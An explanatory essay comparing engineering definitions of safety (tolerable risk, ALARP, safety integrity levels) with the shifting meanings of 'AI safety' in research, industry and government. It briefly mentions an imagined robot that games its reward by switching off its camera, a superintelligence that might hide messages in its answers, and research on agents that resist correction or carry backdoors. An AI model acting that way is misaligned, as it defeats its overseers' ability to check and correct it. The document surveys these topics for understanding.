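# What "safe" means in engineering and in AI, and the attempts to define safe adoption

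## What do engineers mean by safe, and how far do they agree?

In engineering, something is safe if it poses no more risk of harm than people are prepared to tolerate. Engineers who design aircraft, chemical plants, railways and nuclear power stations work to some version of that definition, and so do the regulators who license these systems. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) use the word for a wider range of aims, including preventing extinction, discrimination, accidents, misuse and offensive output. When a government or a company calls for the "safe adoption" of AI, listeners may therefore agree with it and still want different things. The engineering meaning is older and has a more settled vocabulary.

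### Four definitions

That vocabulary starts from harm. The two main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), keep a joint guide, Guide 51, for committees that draft standards. Its third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, and the probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives its new staff the example of water on a staircase, which is a hazard because someone could slip on it. The size of the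 risk depends on who uses the stairs, how often, and whether there is a handrail to grab.

Engineers define safety through risk. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace the dominant definition to William Lowrance's 1976 book *Of Acceptable Risk* and to later textbooks and standards. Lowrance argued that science can measure a risk, but that deciding whether to accept it depends on personal and social values. One of the standards is IEC 61508, a series on electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical reactor when the pressure climbs too high. Its vocabulary is in a separate volume, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Exida's glossary entry *Functional safety* gives the wording associated with the series, and Johnson, in *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*,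 transcribes the clause on tolerable risk. The US Department of Defense has a separate standard, *System Safety* (2012), which engineers cite as MIL-STD-882E.

| Source | What safety is | What settles how much risk is too much |
|---|---|---|
| Lowrance (1976), as Fearnley and Habli report the definition | Being free from, or not causing, unacceptable risk of harm | A judgement of acceptability |
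| Guide 51, by ISO/IEC | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | "the current values of society" |
| IEC 61508, from exida and Johnson | "Freedom from unacceptable risk" | "the current values of society" |
| MIL-STD-882E, by the Department of Defense | Freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness or damage | For "acceptable risk", the official with authority to accept it |

The first three definitions differ only in wording. The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The 2014 edition replaces "unacceptable" with "not tolerable" and includes a note that "acceptable" and "tolerable" are synonyms.

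Unlike the others, the military definition leaves no room for acceptable risk. Read literally, no loaded weapon could meet it. However, the Department of Defense defines system safety as an engineering discipline that aims for acceptable risk within the constraints of military effectiveness, time and cost. The wording varies even within the US government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *safety* lists the military definition beside another that defines safety as an expectation about how a system behaves "under defined conditions".

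In practice, American military engineers work much as civilian engineers do. They rate each hazard on four levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic (such as a death or a loss of $10 million or more), and six levels of probability, and a matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level. Even a catastrophic outcome rated improbable, which generally means a chance of less than one in a million, is a medium risk. The risk counts as eliminated only if the designers remove the hazard itself, which training and warnings cannot do. An official must accept any remaining risk before people or equipment are exposed to it, and a representative of the users must formally agree if the risk is serious or high. The Defense Department thus leaves the judgment of what is tolerable to an official whose decision is recorded, while ISO/IEC leave it to society at large.

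ISO/IEC advise committees to avoid "safe" as an adjective where it adds nothing, because the public often takes it to mean protected from all hazards, which no product is. They recommend naming the objective instead, for example by replacing "safety helmet" with "protective helmet" and "safe floor-covering" with "slip resistant floor-covering". By that standard, "safe AI" is poorly worded because it doesn't specify the hazard or the degree of protection.

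### How much risk Britain tolerates

HSE put numbers on "tolerable" in a scheme it worked out for nuclear power stations in 1988. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme to work risks in general and distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable", which ISO/IEC merge. A tolerable risk is one that society is willing to live with for the sake of some benefit, in the confidence that somebody is controlling it properly. HSE does not call such a risk acceptable, because many people might still refuse to take it or object to having it imposed on them.

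HSE pictures risk as a triangle with three regions. Risks at the top are unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Risks at the bottom are broadly acceptable, comparable to those people treat as trivial in daily life. In the tolerable region between them, the employer or operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

For risks of death, HSE offers figures for the boundaries:

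- 1 in 1,000 a year is the most that a substantial group of workers should face.
- 1 in 10,000 a year is the limit for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society".
- 1 in a million a year, for workers and public alike, is the line below which a risk is broadly acceptable.
- 1 in 5,000 a year is the highest tolerable frequency for an accident at a major industrial site that would kill 50 people or more.

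HSE based its limit for large accidents on a political judgment about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed the reports on the risk there, and ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE then applied that judgment to other major industrial sites, but warned that it might not suit burst dams or crowds in stadiums.

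"Reasonably practicable" is a legal phrase. According to HSE, the issue in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) was whether a mine owner could practicably have prevented any possibility of a rock fall. The Court of Appeal said owners must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble of averting it, and are excused only if they show that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously not be.

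ALARP is deliberately weighted towards safety. A precaution fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis if it costs more than it is worth, but under ALARP the employer must adopt it unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The greater the initial risk, the greater the disproportion HSE may demand. Usually nobody does this calculation, and inspectors instead compare the precautions in place with recognised good practice, which HSE settles in discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. HSE also tells its staff that an ALARP risk is still a risk and will harm some people.

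HSE concedes that the numerical limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate among workers was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services, all far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE can also act on a risk that is below the broadly acceptable line. In the later 1990s the use of gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, which is below that line. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because landlords who skipped cheap checks were putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. People minded this unfairness, which the average over the whole population did not show.

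### From a tolerable frequency to an integrity level

Engineers use IEC 61508 to turn a tolerable frequency into a specification for equipment. Take a chemical reactor whose pressure rises dangerously high once in ten years on average. A protective system should then shut the reactor down, and if it fails, the vessel bursts. Suppose everyone concerned has agreed to tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. Engineers must then work out how often the protective system may fail when it is needed.

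Bursts happen at the rate of dangerous demands multiplied by the probability that the system fails on any one of them. The demand rate is 0.1 a year and the tolerable accident frequency is 0.00005 a year, so:

$$\text{probability of failure on demand} = \frac{0.00005}{0.1} = 0.0005$$

That is 1 failure in 2,000 demands. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* names the same two inputs, the demand rate and the tolerable rate of hazardous events. The next step is to look up which of the four safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508 this figure falls under. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial electronics, reproduces the band for each level for systems that face at most one demand a year. The last column applies these bands to this reactor.

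| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | One burst in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to under 0.01 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to under 0.001 | 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | 100,000 to 1 million years |

A probability of 0.0005 falls in SIL 3. This table applies because the reactor places a demand on the function only once in ten years. The IEC has a second table for functions that act more often or continuously, with targets in dangerous failures per hour.

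Some SIL 3 devices would still fail too often. One at the weak end of the band, failing almost once in 1,000 demands, would allow a burst about every 10,000 years, twice the agreed rate. The required SIL also depends on the demand rate. If the pressure runs high once a year, the system must fail on no more than 1 demand in 20,000, which raises the requirement to SIL 4. The multiplication also assumes that whatever drives the pressure up does not disable the protection, but a power cut might well do both.

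IEC 61508 gives engineers a disciplined way to meet a target, but somebody has to choose the target first, in this case 0.00005 bursts a year. If a burst would kill a particular neighbour who is always at home, that person's yearly risk is 1 in 20,000. This is half of HSE's limit for the public and fifty times the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable, so a British operator would still have to ask whether one more safeguard was reasonably practicable.

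### Reliability and security

Safety is different from reliability, the likelihood that a system performs its specified function, though the two are easy to confuse. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws seven lessons from the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. The first is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". For example, a shutdown system that trips every month for no reason is unreliable but may still be safe.

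Aviation is the opposite case. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on the assurance of critical software, report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements, and that investigators have traced all of them to requirements that did not cover some hazard. Their example is MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. In two fatal crashes the sensor reading was wrong and MCAS responded as designed, so more reliable software would still have pushed the nose down. The designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor.

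Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, distinguishes safety from security by intent. Unintended harm is a safety accident, and harm that somebody causes maliciously is a security event. (Intent alone does not make harm a security event, he adds, since a surgeon means to make the incision and has good reason to.) If a driverless car misreads a "slow down" sign in fog and hits a pedestrian, that is a safety failure, but the same collision would be a security failure if a vandal had put stickers on the sign to fool the car. The difference matters for calculations like the one above, because people can measure how often fog occurs, whereas an attacker chooses when to act.

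Bloomfield and Rushby instead distinguish safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security the harm the environment may do to the system. The two tests usually give the same result, but they differ for a lightning strike on a control room, which comes from outside and involves no malice. The Department of Defense is closer to Habli, since it counts death, injury or damage as a mishap only when unintentional, though it also includes some environmental effects of planned events.

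### Where the agreement came from

Engineers agree on practice as well as on wording. ISO/IEC tell designers first to change the design so that the hazard disappears or shrinks, then to add guards and protective devices, and to rely on instructions to the user only for whatever risk remains. They use this order because experience has shown that even good guards fail or get bypassed, and that people may not follow instructions. The Department of Defense has five steps in the same order, with signs, training and protective equipment last. British rules on hazardous substances, as HSE sets them out, also leave protective equipment until last.

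Fearnley and Habli, following Leveson, describe a conception of safety that grew out of discussion among customers, regulators, user groups, insurers, professional societies and standards organisations. They had practical reasons to converge on tolerable risk. A definition that demanded no risk at all would be unworkable for an insurer that has to price a loss, a court that has to decide whether a defendant did enough, or a regulator that has to allow some factories to open.

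Liability then kept firms using the same definition. HSE tells its inspectors that a British employer who departs from recognised good practice must show that the alternative controls the risk at least as well. Fearnley and Habli note that compliance with the international standards is often used as evidence that a company has met its legal duties. Following the common standard is therefore the cheap and defensible choice for most firms, and they learn its vocabulary along with its rules.

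HSE published its reasoning when worry over mad cow disease, railway safety and food had led people to ask how officials make decisions about safety. Earlier disasters had already led several industries to adopt the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The military approach is older than the British one. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › Historical Revision Information* dates the first MIL-STD-882 to 15 July 1969, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current version to 27 September 2023.

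The standards committees' procedures also affected the result. A guide such as Guide 51 needs the approval of at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, and the IEC describes its formal decisions as expressing, "as nearly as possible, an international consensus" of national committees. Rules like these favour wording general enough for makers of lifts, pacemakers and pumps to accept, which probably explains some of the agreement.

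All of this was easier because the systems had clear boundaries. Fearnley and Habli, citing Erik Hollnagel and colleagues, recall that older systems depended little on information technology, followed fixed rules and had few links to one another, so people could understand their inner workings with some confidence. Regulators could also insist on a known setting. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation authority certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane, which trained pilots then fly.

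Guide 51 rests on the same assumption. ISO/IEC ask designers to consider a product's intended use and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. HSE likewise limits an employer's duty to reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. A designer can account for the use and misuse of a ladder or a reactor because someone can list in advance most of what people will do with it.

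### Where it runs out

Engineers agree that there is a line between tolerable and intolerable risk, but they agree much less on where it falls. In a document on nuclear risk available from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) cautions that the nuclear limits do not apply unchanged to other industries, because people accept some hazards more readily than others. HSE also accepts that what is tolerable may differ between societies, and between peace and war. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in its vocabulary for electrical energy storage, says only that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case".

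The limit on acceptable risk varies even around a single chemical plant. HSE generally advises against new housing where the yearly risk of death exceeds 10 in a million, a tenth of its limit for the public. This is largely because refusing permission for a new house costs much less than altering a site that already has neighbours.

HSE openly acknowledges that these choices are value judgements. The boundaries are set through deliberation and negotiation, and they reflect the preferences of those involved. There are no agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or for the special dread of cancer. HSE's scheme also combines principles that can conflict. The upper limit rests on the principle that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, while below that limit the scheme relies mostly on comparing the costs and benefits of each precaution.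 Habli concludes more generally that acceptability is a social notion, not a technical one, so one must ask to whom a risk is unacceptable, and given what other considerations. Two competent engineers can therefore share a definition of safety and agree on every probability for the same plant, but still disagree about whether it is safe.

People are apt to forget this when they have published numbers to use. HSE called its figures guidelines to be used with common sense, and stressed that the document explained HSE's own decisions and did not tell companies what to do. Industry still uses the document widely, and process-safety consultants have objected to how it does so. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise the targets themselves as well as the people who use them.

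Leveson disagrees more fundamentally, about what kind of thing can be safe. As Dobbe explains, she treats safety as an emergent property of a whole sociotechnical system, which includes the equipment, the people who operate it, and the organisations and rules around them, so no component has it alone. She therefore defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the worst conditions arise in its environment. This definition directs designers to the states they can rule out. HSE treats a hazard as something closer to an intrinsic property, such as a liquid's flammability, although it too prefers to analyse how the liquid is stored, because people can control that.

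Dobbe applies this view to the crash of a Tesla near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The car was driving on Autopilot and did not brake when a lorry crossed the road ahead, and the driver died. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The US accident investigators acknowledged both drivers' errors, but also found that the design had allowed the Tesla driver to disengage from the task for long periods and to use Autopilot in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against. The system could not have identified a lorry crossing its path. Measuring the camera's failure rate would have revealed little about these problems.

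Leveson therefore doubts that probabilistic risk analysis is the best way to understand safety. The reactor calculation illustrates her concern. It includes the rate at which the protective system fails, but can account for a manager who postpones maintenance only through a guessed correction to a number. However, a list of constraints does not tell a regulator how much safety is enough, and HSE's limits are at least an attempt to define that. Many, including Bloomfield and Rushby and Habli, agree with Leveson that the whole system must be considered, but integrity levels remain in use despite her doubts about probability.

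Hollnagel objects to defining safety by its absence. In a 2015 white paper, he and his colleagues call the usual conception Safety-I, under which a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. Their alternative, Safety-II, defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. If an operation fails once in 10,000 times, investigators study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes, many of which happened because nurses, pilots or controllers adjusted to circumstances that no procedure covered. Safety-II therefore treats people as a resource for safety, whereas Safety-I tends to treat them as a source of error. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge this as a different way of understanding safety, but observe that a dominant definition, especially in industry, is still based on unacceptable risk.

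Hollnagel's conception suits hospitals and control rooms, where staff adapt all day and failures are frequent enough to compare with successes. It is less useful for rare catastrophes. The 737 MAX completed many uneventful flights before the first crash, and studying what went right on them would not necessarily have revealed the weakness in MCAS. Habli offers a second wording, "protection from unacceptable risk of harm", which is closer to Hollnagel's conception because it stresses the capacity to keep adjusting, but it still refers to unacceptable risk.

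These definitions fit general-purpose AI badly, because it can do many different tasks and its developers offer it without a particular setting in which anyone could list the hazards. Habli describes this difficulty, as do Bloomfield and Rushby. Much AI research also pursues alignment, the attempt to make a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. None of the four definitions includes this idea.

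## What has the term AI safety been used to mean?

The term "AI safety" was borrowed from engineering and first applied to machines that nobody had built yet. Machine-learning researchers then used it for accidents in ordinary systems, critics of the industry extended it to harms such as discrimination, and companies applied it to the filters that stop chatbots producing offensive text. Governments drew on all of these meanings, and in 2025 Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes.

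### A name for the fear of superintelligence

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says he coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", or "AI Safety" for short, in 2010 and presented the idea at a conference in 2011 (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*). He and his co-author acknowledge that someone may have used the phrase informally before, and they cite a 1995 article with "Safe AI" in its title. Before 2010, people with the same concern mostly used the terms "machine ethics" or "Friendly AI".

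Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, chose the engineering term to argue against the ethicists' approach. He objected that people have never agreed on an ethical code to give a machine, and that a machine with human-like morals would sometimes behave as badly as humans do. He wanted machines to be "inherently safe and law abiding" instead. His proposals mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One is to seal such a system in isolated hardware and ask it only questions that a person could have answered unaided. For example, a scientist who has two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years of work, and doesn't know which is more promising could ask the machine which to try first. The answer fits into a single bit, so it would be hard for the machine to hide a message in it, and the scientist could have made the same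 choice by luck.

In *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, Yampolskiy compared AI safety engineering to product design, where one asks whether the system strictly follows its formal specification. A safety engineer would want more than that, since MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also did what its designers had specified. Yampolskiy's version also has no place for tolerable risk. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that one failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery, so the goal must be that no attack ever gets past the safety mechanisms, which they call unachievable. No such machine could be safe by this standard, and Yampolskiy accepted this in the interview, where he said he thought fully autonomous machines could never be safe and nobody should build them.

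MIRI also worried about superintelligence, but it doubted that safety engineering would be enough. At the end of 2015, its *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* divided the field into three parts, using the analogy of a voyage to the Moon. Safety engineering means building a system that offers "acceptable levels of safety", which for a rocket includes surviving the launch. Target selection is choosing the landing site. Alignment, the part MIRI took on, is plotting the course, or working out "how in principle to direct a powerful AI system towards a specific goal".

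MIRI described safety engineering in words close to ISO/IEC's, but its own research left out both the systems then in use and the question of which goals are worth having. It suggested that programming an immensely powerful computer to reliably make as much diamond as possible would complete a large share of alignment research. A computer could meet this benchmark even if it turned a city into diamond.

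### Accidents in ordinary machine learning

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave the phrase a more modest meaning. Chris Olah, one of the six, complained in a launch note that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wanted to base the concerns on real machine-learning research. The paper itself, by Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems". It sets out five problems, and illustrates them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

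- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: it must learn to bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, although its owner has no time to check every item.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with mopping, but must not try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
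- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Researchers can study all five on existing systems, even if they think superintelligence is a fantasy. Amodei and colleagues explicitly excluded privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, which they supported as separate work.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker defined the scope differently in the same year. In their timeline of AI failures, they count any case in which an AI fails at what it was designed to do, except failures caused by hacking. The timeline includes a factory robot that killed a man, software that tagged black people as gorillas, and a program for predicting reoffending that "acted racist". It also includes a Go program's defeat in a game, which harmed nobody.

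The accident agenda has a further gap, which comes from how it defines and classifies accidents. Amodei and colleagues say that an accident happens when a designer had some objective in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results, so a harm that the designer expected and accepted doesn't count. They also sort the problems by where in the technical design process things went wrong. Raji and Dobbe, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for aspects of each that such frameworks do not adequately address. On the system-safety view that Dobbe takes from Leveson, many of these aspects would probably lie outside the software, in the organisations that buy and supervise it.

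The broader meaning probably helped researchers whose main worry was extinction. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker recall that people had dismissed their field as science fiction or pseudoscience, and university departments were much more willing to accept a label that also covered driverless cars. But "AI safety" no longer referred specifically to preventing extinction. Some researchers began to distinguish "long-term" from "short-term" safety, but this implied that the danger was far off, which many of them doubted. Others moved to "AI alignment", which was more specific, or to "AI existential safety", which clearly excluded work on car crashes. Many have since gone back to "AI safety" as shorthand for preventing extinction, so a newcomer may hear both the narrow and broad senses in the same conversation.

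### Harm that has already happened

Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and unfair automated decisions mostly call their field AI ethics. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes them as stressing the need to mitigate "well-documented, present-day harms of AI systems". Some of them have objected to how others use the word "safety", because if it refers only to human extinction, a biased system that keeps someone from getting medical care does not count as unsafe.

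Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made a similar objection at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. She spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes her to be asking whose safety is at stake. People who speak of risk to humanity don't have to answer that, because everyone is at risk, but people who study hiring software do, because it may work well for most applicants and still turn away women or members of a racial minority.

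The engineering definition partly supports this complaint. A diagnostic tool that works less well for minority ethnic patients can injure them, which counts as harm under Guide 51. An unfair job rejection is not an injury or damage to property or the environment, so calling it a safety failure requires a broader definition of harm.

A focus on well-documented harm also leaves out catastrophes that have not happened yet. Engineers set a limit of one reactor burst in 20,000 years without waiting for one to burst. People who worry about extinction can fairly claim to follow the same practice, though they have no record of failures from which to estimate a rate.

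### Filters and "trust and safety"

Online platforms had long used "safety" in another sense, employing "trust and safety" teams to deal with abuse, fraud and illegal posts, and AI developers adopted the name. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harm from current systems.

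Most people who use a chatbot encounter the company's idea of safety when the chatbot refuses a request. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for members of the British Parliament, says that commercial products usually come with "safety guardrails and filters" to stop harmful content, and that these can fail. The implicit definition is that an output is safe if it does not fall into a forbidden category, such as hate or violence.

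This kind of safety prevents some harm and is easy to measure, since a company can count how often forbidden text gets through. But it applies only to the text itself, whereas an engineer would ask what happens when somebody acts on it. A chatbot that recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug has broken no rule against hate or violence, and a filter that blocks a nurse's question about overdoses may leave a patient worse off.

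### Studies of the field

Several researchers have studied who does AI safety and what they work on. Their answers differ, largely because they looked in different places.

Ahmed and colleagues studied the culture of the field through four "sites": web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas are effective altruism (a movement to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future) and the study of existential risk. Funding helped it grow, including grants in 2022 from the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which soon went bankrupt. Members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a steady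 influence on public debate.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addresses one of the concerns in this study, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check their claims.

Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe only this community, not parallel ones. They therefore explain well how people who fear existential risk became so influential, but cannot determine what share of safety research these people produce.

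In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which closed on 1 November 2023, the day the British summit opened, found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. After reading and excluding papers, they were left with 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk.

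| Type of risk | Papers | What such papers study, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | Mislabelled or corrupted data |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | Systems whose inner workings people cannot follow |
| System misspecification | 66 | Requirements that somebody got wrong |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | Agents whose goals conflict with human preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | Agents that try dangerous actions while learning |
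| Adversarial attack | 49 | Inputs that an attacker designs to fool a system |
| Non-stationary distribution | 47 | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | Agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction |

The counts add up to 475, so some papers must appear under more than one heading. Papers that directly discuss extinction are in the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of safety work on older technologies. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh adds that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are already fixing brittle systems.

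The evidence for this breadth is good, but some of the breadth comes from how the papers were selected. A paper on making a classifier "robust" to noisy data could enter the sample if its writers gave a safety motive, even if they had never thought of themselves as doing AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place, and most papers that had not been peer reviewed. The small number in the last row also understates the interest in catastrophe, because some of the 57 papers on control deal with goals that diverge from human ones.

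The scarcity of real-world testing also weakens the comparison with older engineering. Only 7 of the 383 papers report it, while 115 develop and test algorithms and 86 use simulated agents. With only this kind of evidence, an aircraft certifier would know a lot about components but little about how the aeroplane performs in service.

In March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared AI safety research with AI ethics research in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They collected all 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers. Of the safety papers, 383 came from their earlier study and 1,397 were new, drawn from 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers. Working from titles and abstracts, they looked for words typical of each set, and one of them labelled every paper with up to three specific risks.

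Ethics papers use words to do with racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and people's lack of recourse against a decision, while safety papers refer more to catastrophe, software bugs, unfamiliar inputs and hidden "backdoors" in models. Some risks appear almost entirely in one field's papers, such as management by algorithm at work (ethics) and outsiders tampering with the reward signals that an agent learns from (safety). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven concerns that both fields share, among them poor benchmarks, systems that nobody can interpret, weak governance and malicious use. Even on these, researchers in the two fields often have different aims. On interpretability, ethics researchers tend to ask whether a person refused a loan gets an explanation she can act on, while safety researchers want to see inside a model to monitor and control it.

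They also measured whether the fields are converging. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists from the two fields were. The similarity has risen over the years, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike, which would account for some of the rise.

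Noise and outliers were the largest category in the 2025 review, but after the researchers added the laboratories' work, the largest was system misspecification, which includes overfitting and bad benchmarks. They had also revised their categories, so the two rankings aren't strictly comparable. Still, a description of "the AI safety field" evidently depends a good deal on whether one starts from journals, company laboratories or forums.

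Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics also seem to work mostly apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, in which researchers' links were mostly within their own field and the connections between fields were fragile. Part of the difference is about evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on a survey of 93 experts and interviews with 17, finds that interviews and other qualitative methods are underused but highly valued for explaining how harm comes about, in a community that favours quantitative methods.

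### What governments meant

The British government chose a very broad meaning for its AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rough reports that it interpreted AI safety as the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. Almost everyone described so far could accept this definition, which is useful for a host who wants rival governments and companies to attend. But the definition describes an activity without setting a standard for how much harm may remain, which an engineer needs to know.

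American policymakers gave the term two narrower meanings that hardly overlap. Wang compares the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022, with SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. The Blueprint's first principle is "Safe and Effective Systems". In Wang's reading, it follows conventional safety science by aiming to keep risk within an acceptable threshold when people use the technology under standard conditions, through measures such as independent audits and limits on data use. It counts discrimination among the harms. SB 1047 mainly aimed to stop certain powerful models from causing mass casualties or very large financial losses, partly out of fear of malicious users.

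Under SB 1047, a hiring program that rejected qualified women would have raised no safety issue. A model could satisfy the Blueprint's concern with bias and ordinary use and still help a criminal disable a power grid. Wang concludes that the two documents "fundamentally disagree on the definition of safety". Neither established a legal definition, because the Blueprint was not binding and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

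President Biden's executive order of October 2023 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI avoided choosing one meaning of "safety" by including nearly everything, from civil rights and disruption at work to biological weapons. Wang explains this breadth with an idea from sociology, the "boundary object", something that different groups can use together without agreeing exactly what it is. The best case for leaving "safety" vague is that it let people who would never have agreed on a definition work on one order. Wang also warns that this vagueness allows officials to present competition with China as a matter of safety and so avoid debating it on its merits.

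These definitions are all Western. In February 2025 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, announced a series of commentaries on how countries outside the West define AI safety and question Western versions of it. Brookings' *A new writing series* (2025) presents the series as a way to bring in a wider range of experience.

### From safety to security

Britain had set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit, and the United States soon set up its own. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security",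 although the centre's work was to include national-security risks.

Politics probably had much to do with the shift from "safety" to "security". Early attempts to make chatbots safe had often targeted racial and gender bias, and by 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in the technology industry associated "AI safety" with left-wing censorship. "Security" sounded tougher and didn't have that association, but it already had its own meaning.

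Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent, as Habli does, and define AI security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They use the example of Alice sending Bob a message to show that a safeguard that works against accidents may do nothing against an attacker. If the only danger is a noisy line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number that she calculates from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something went wrong on the way. But an enemy who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

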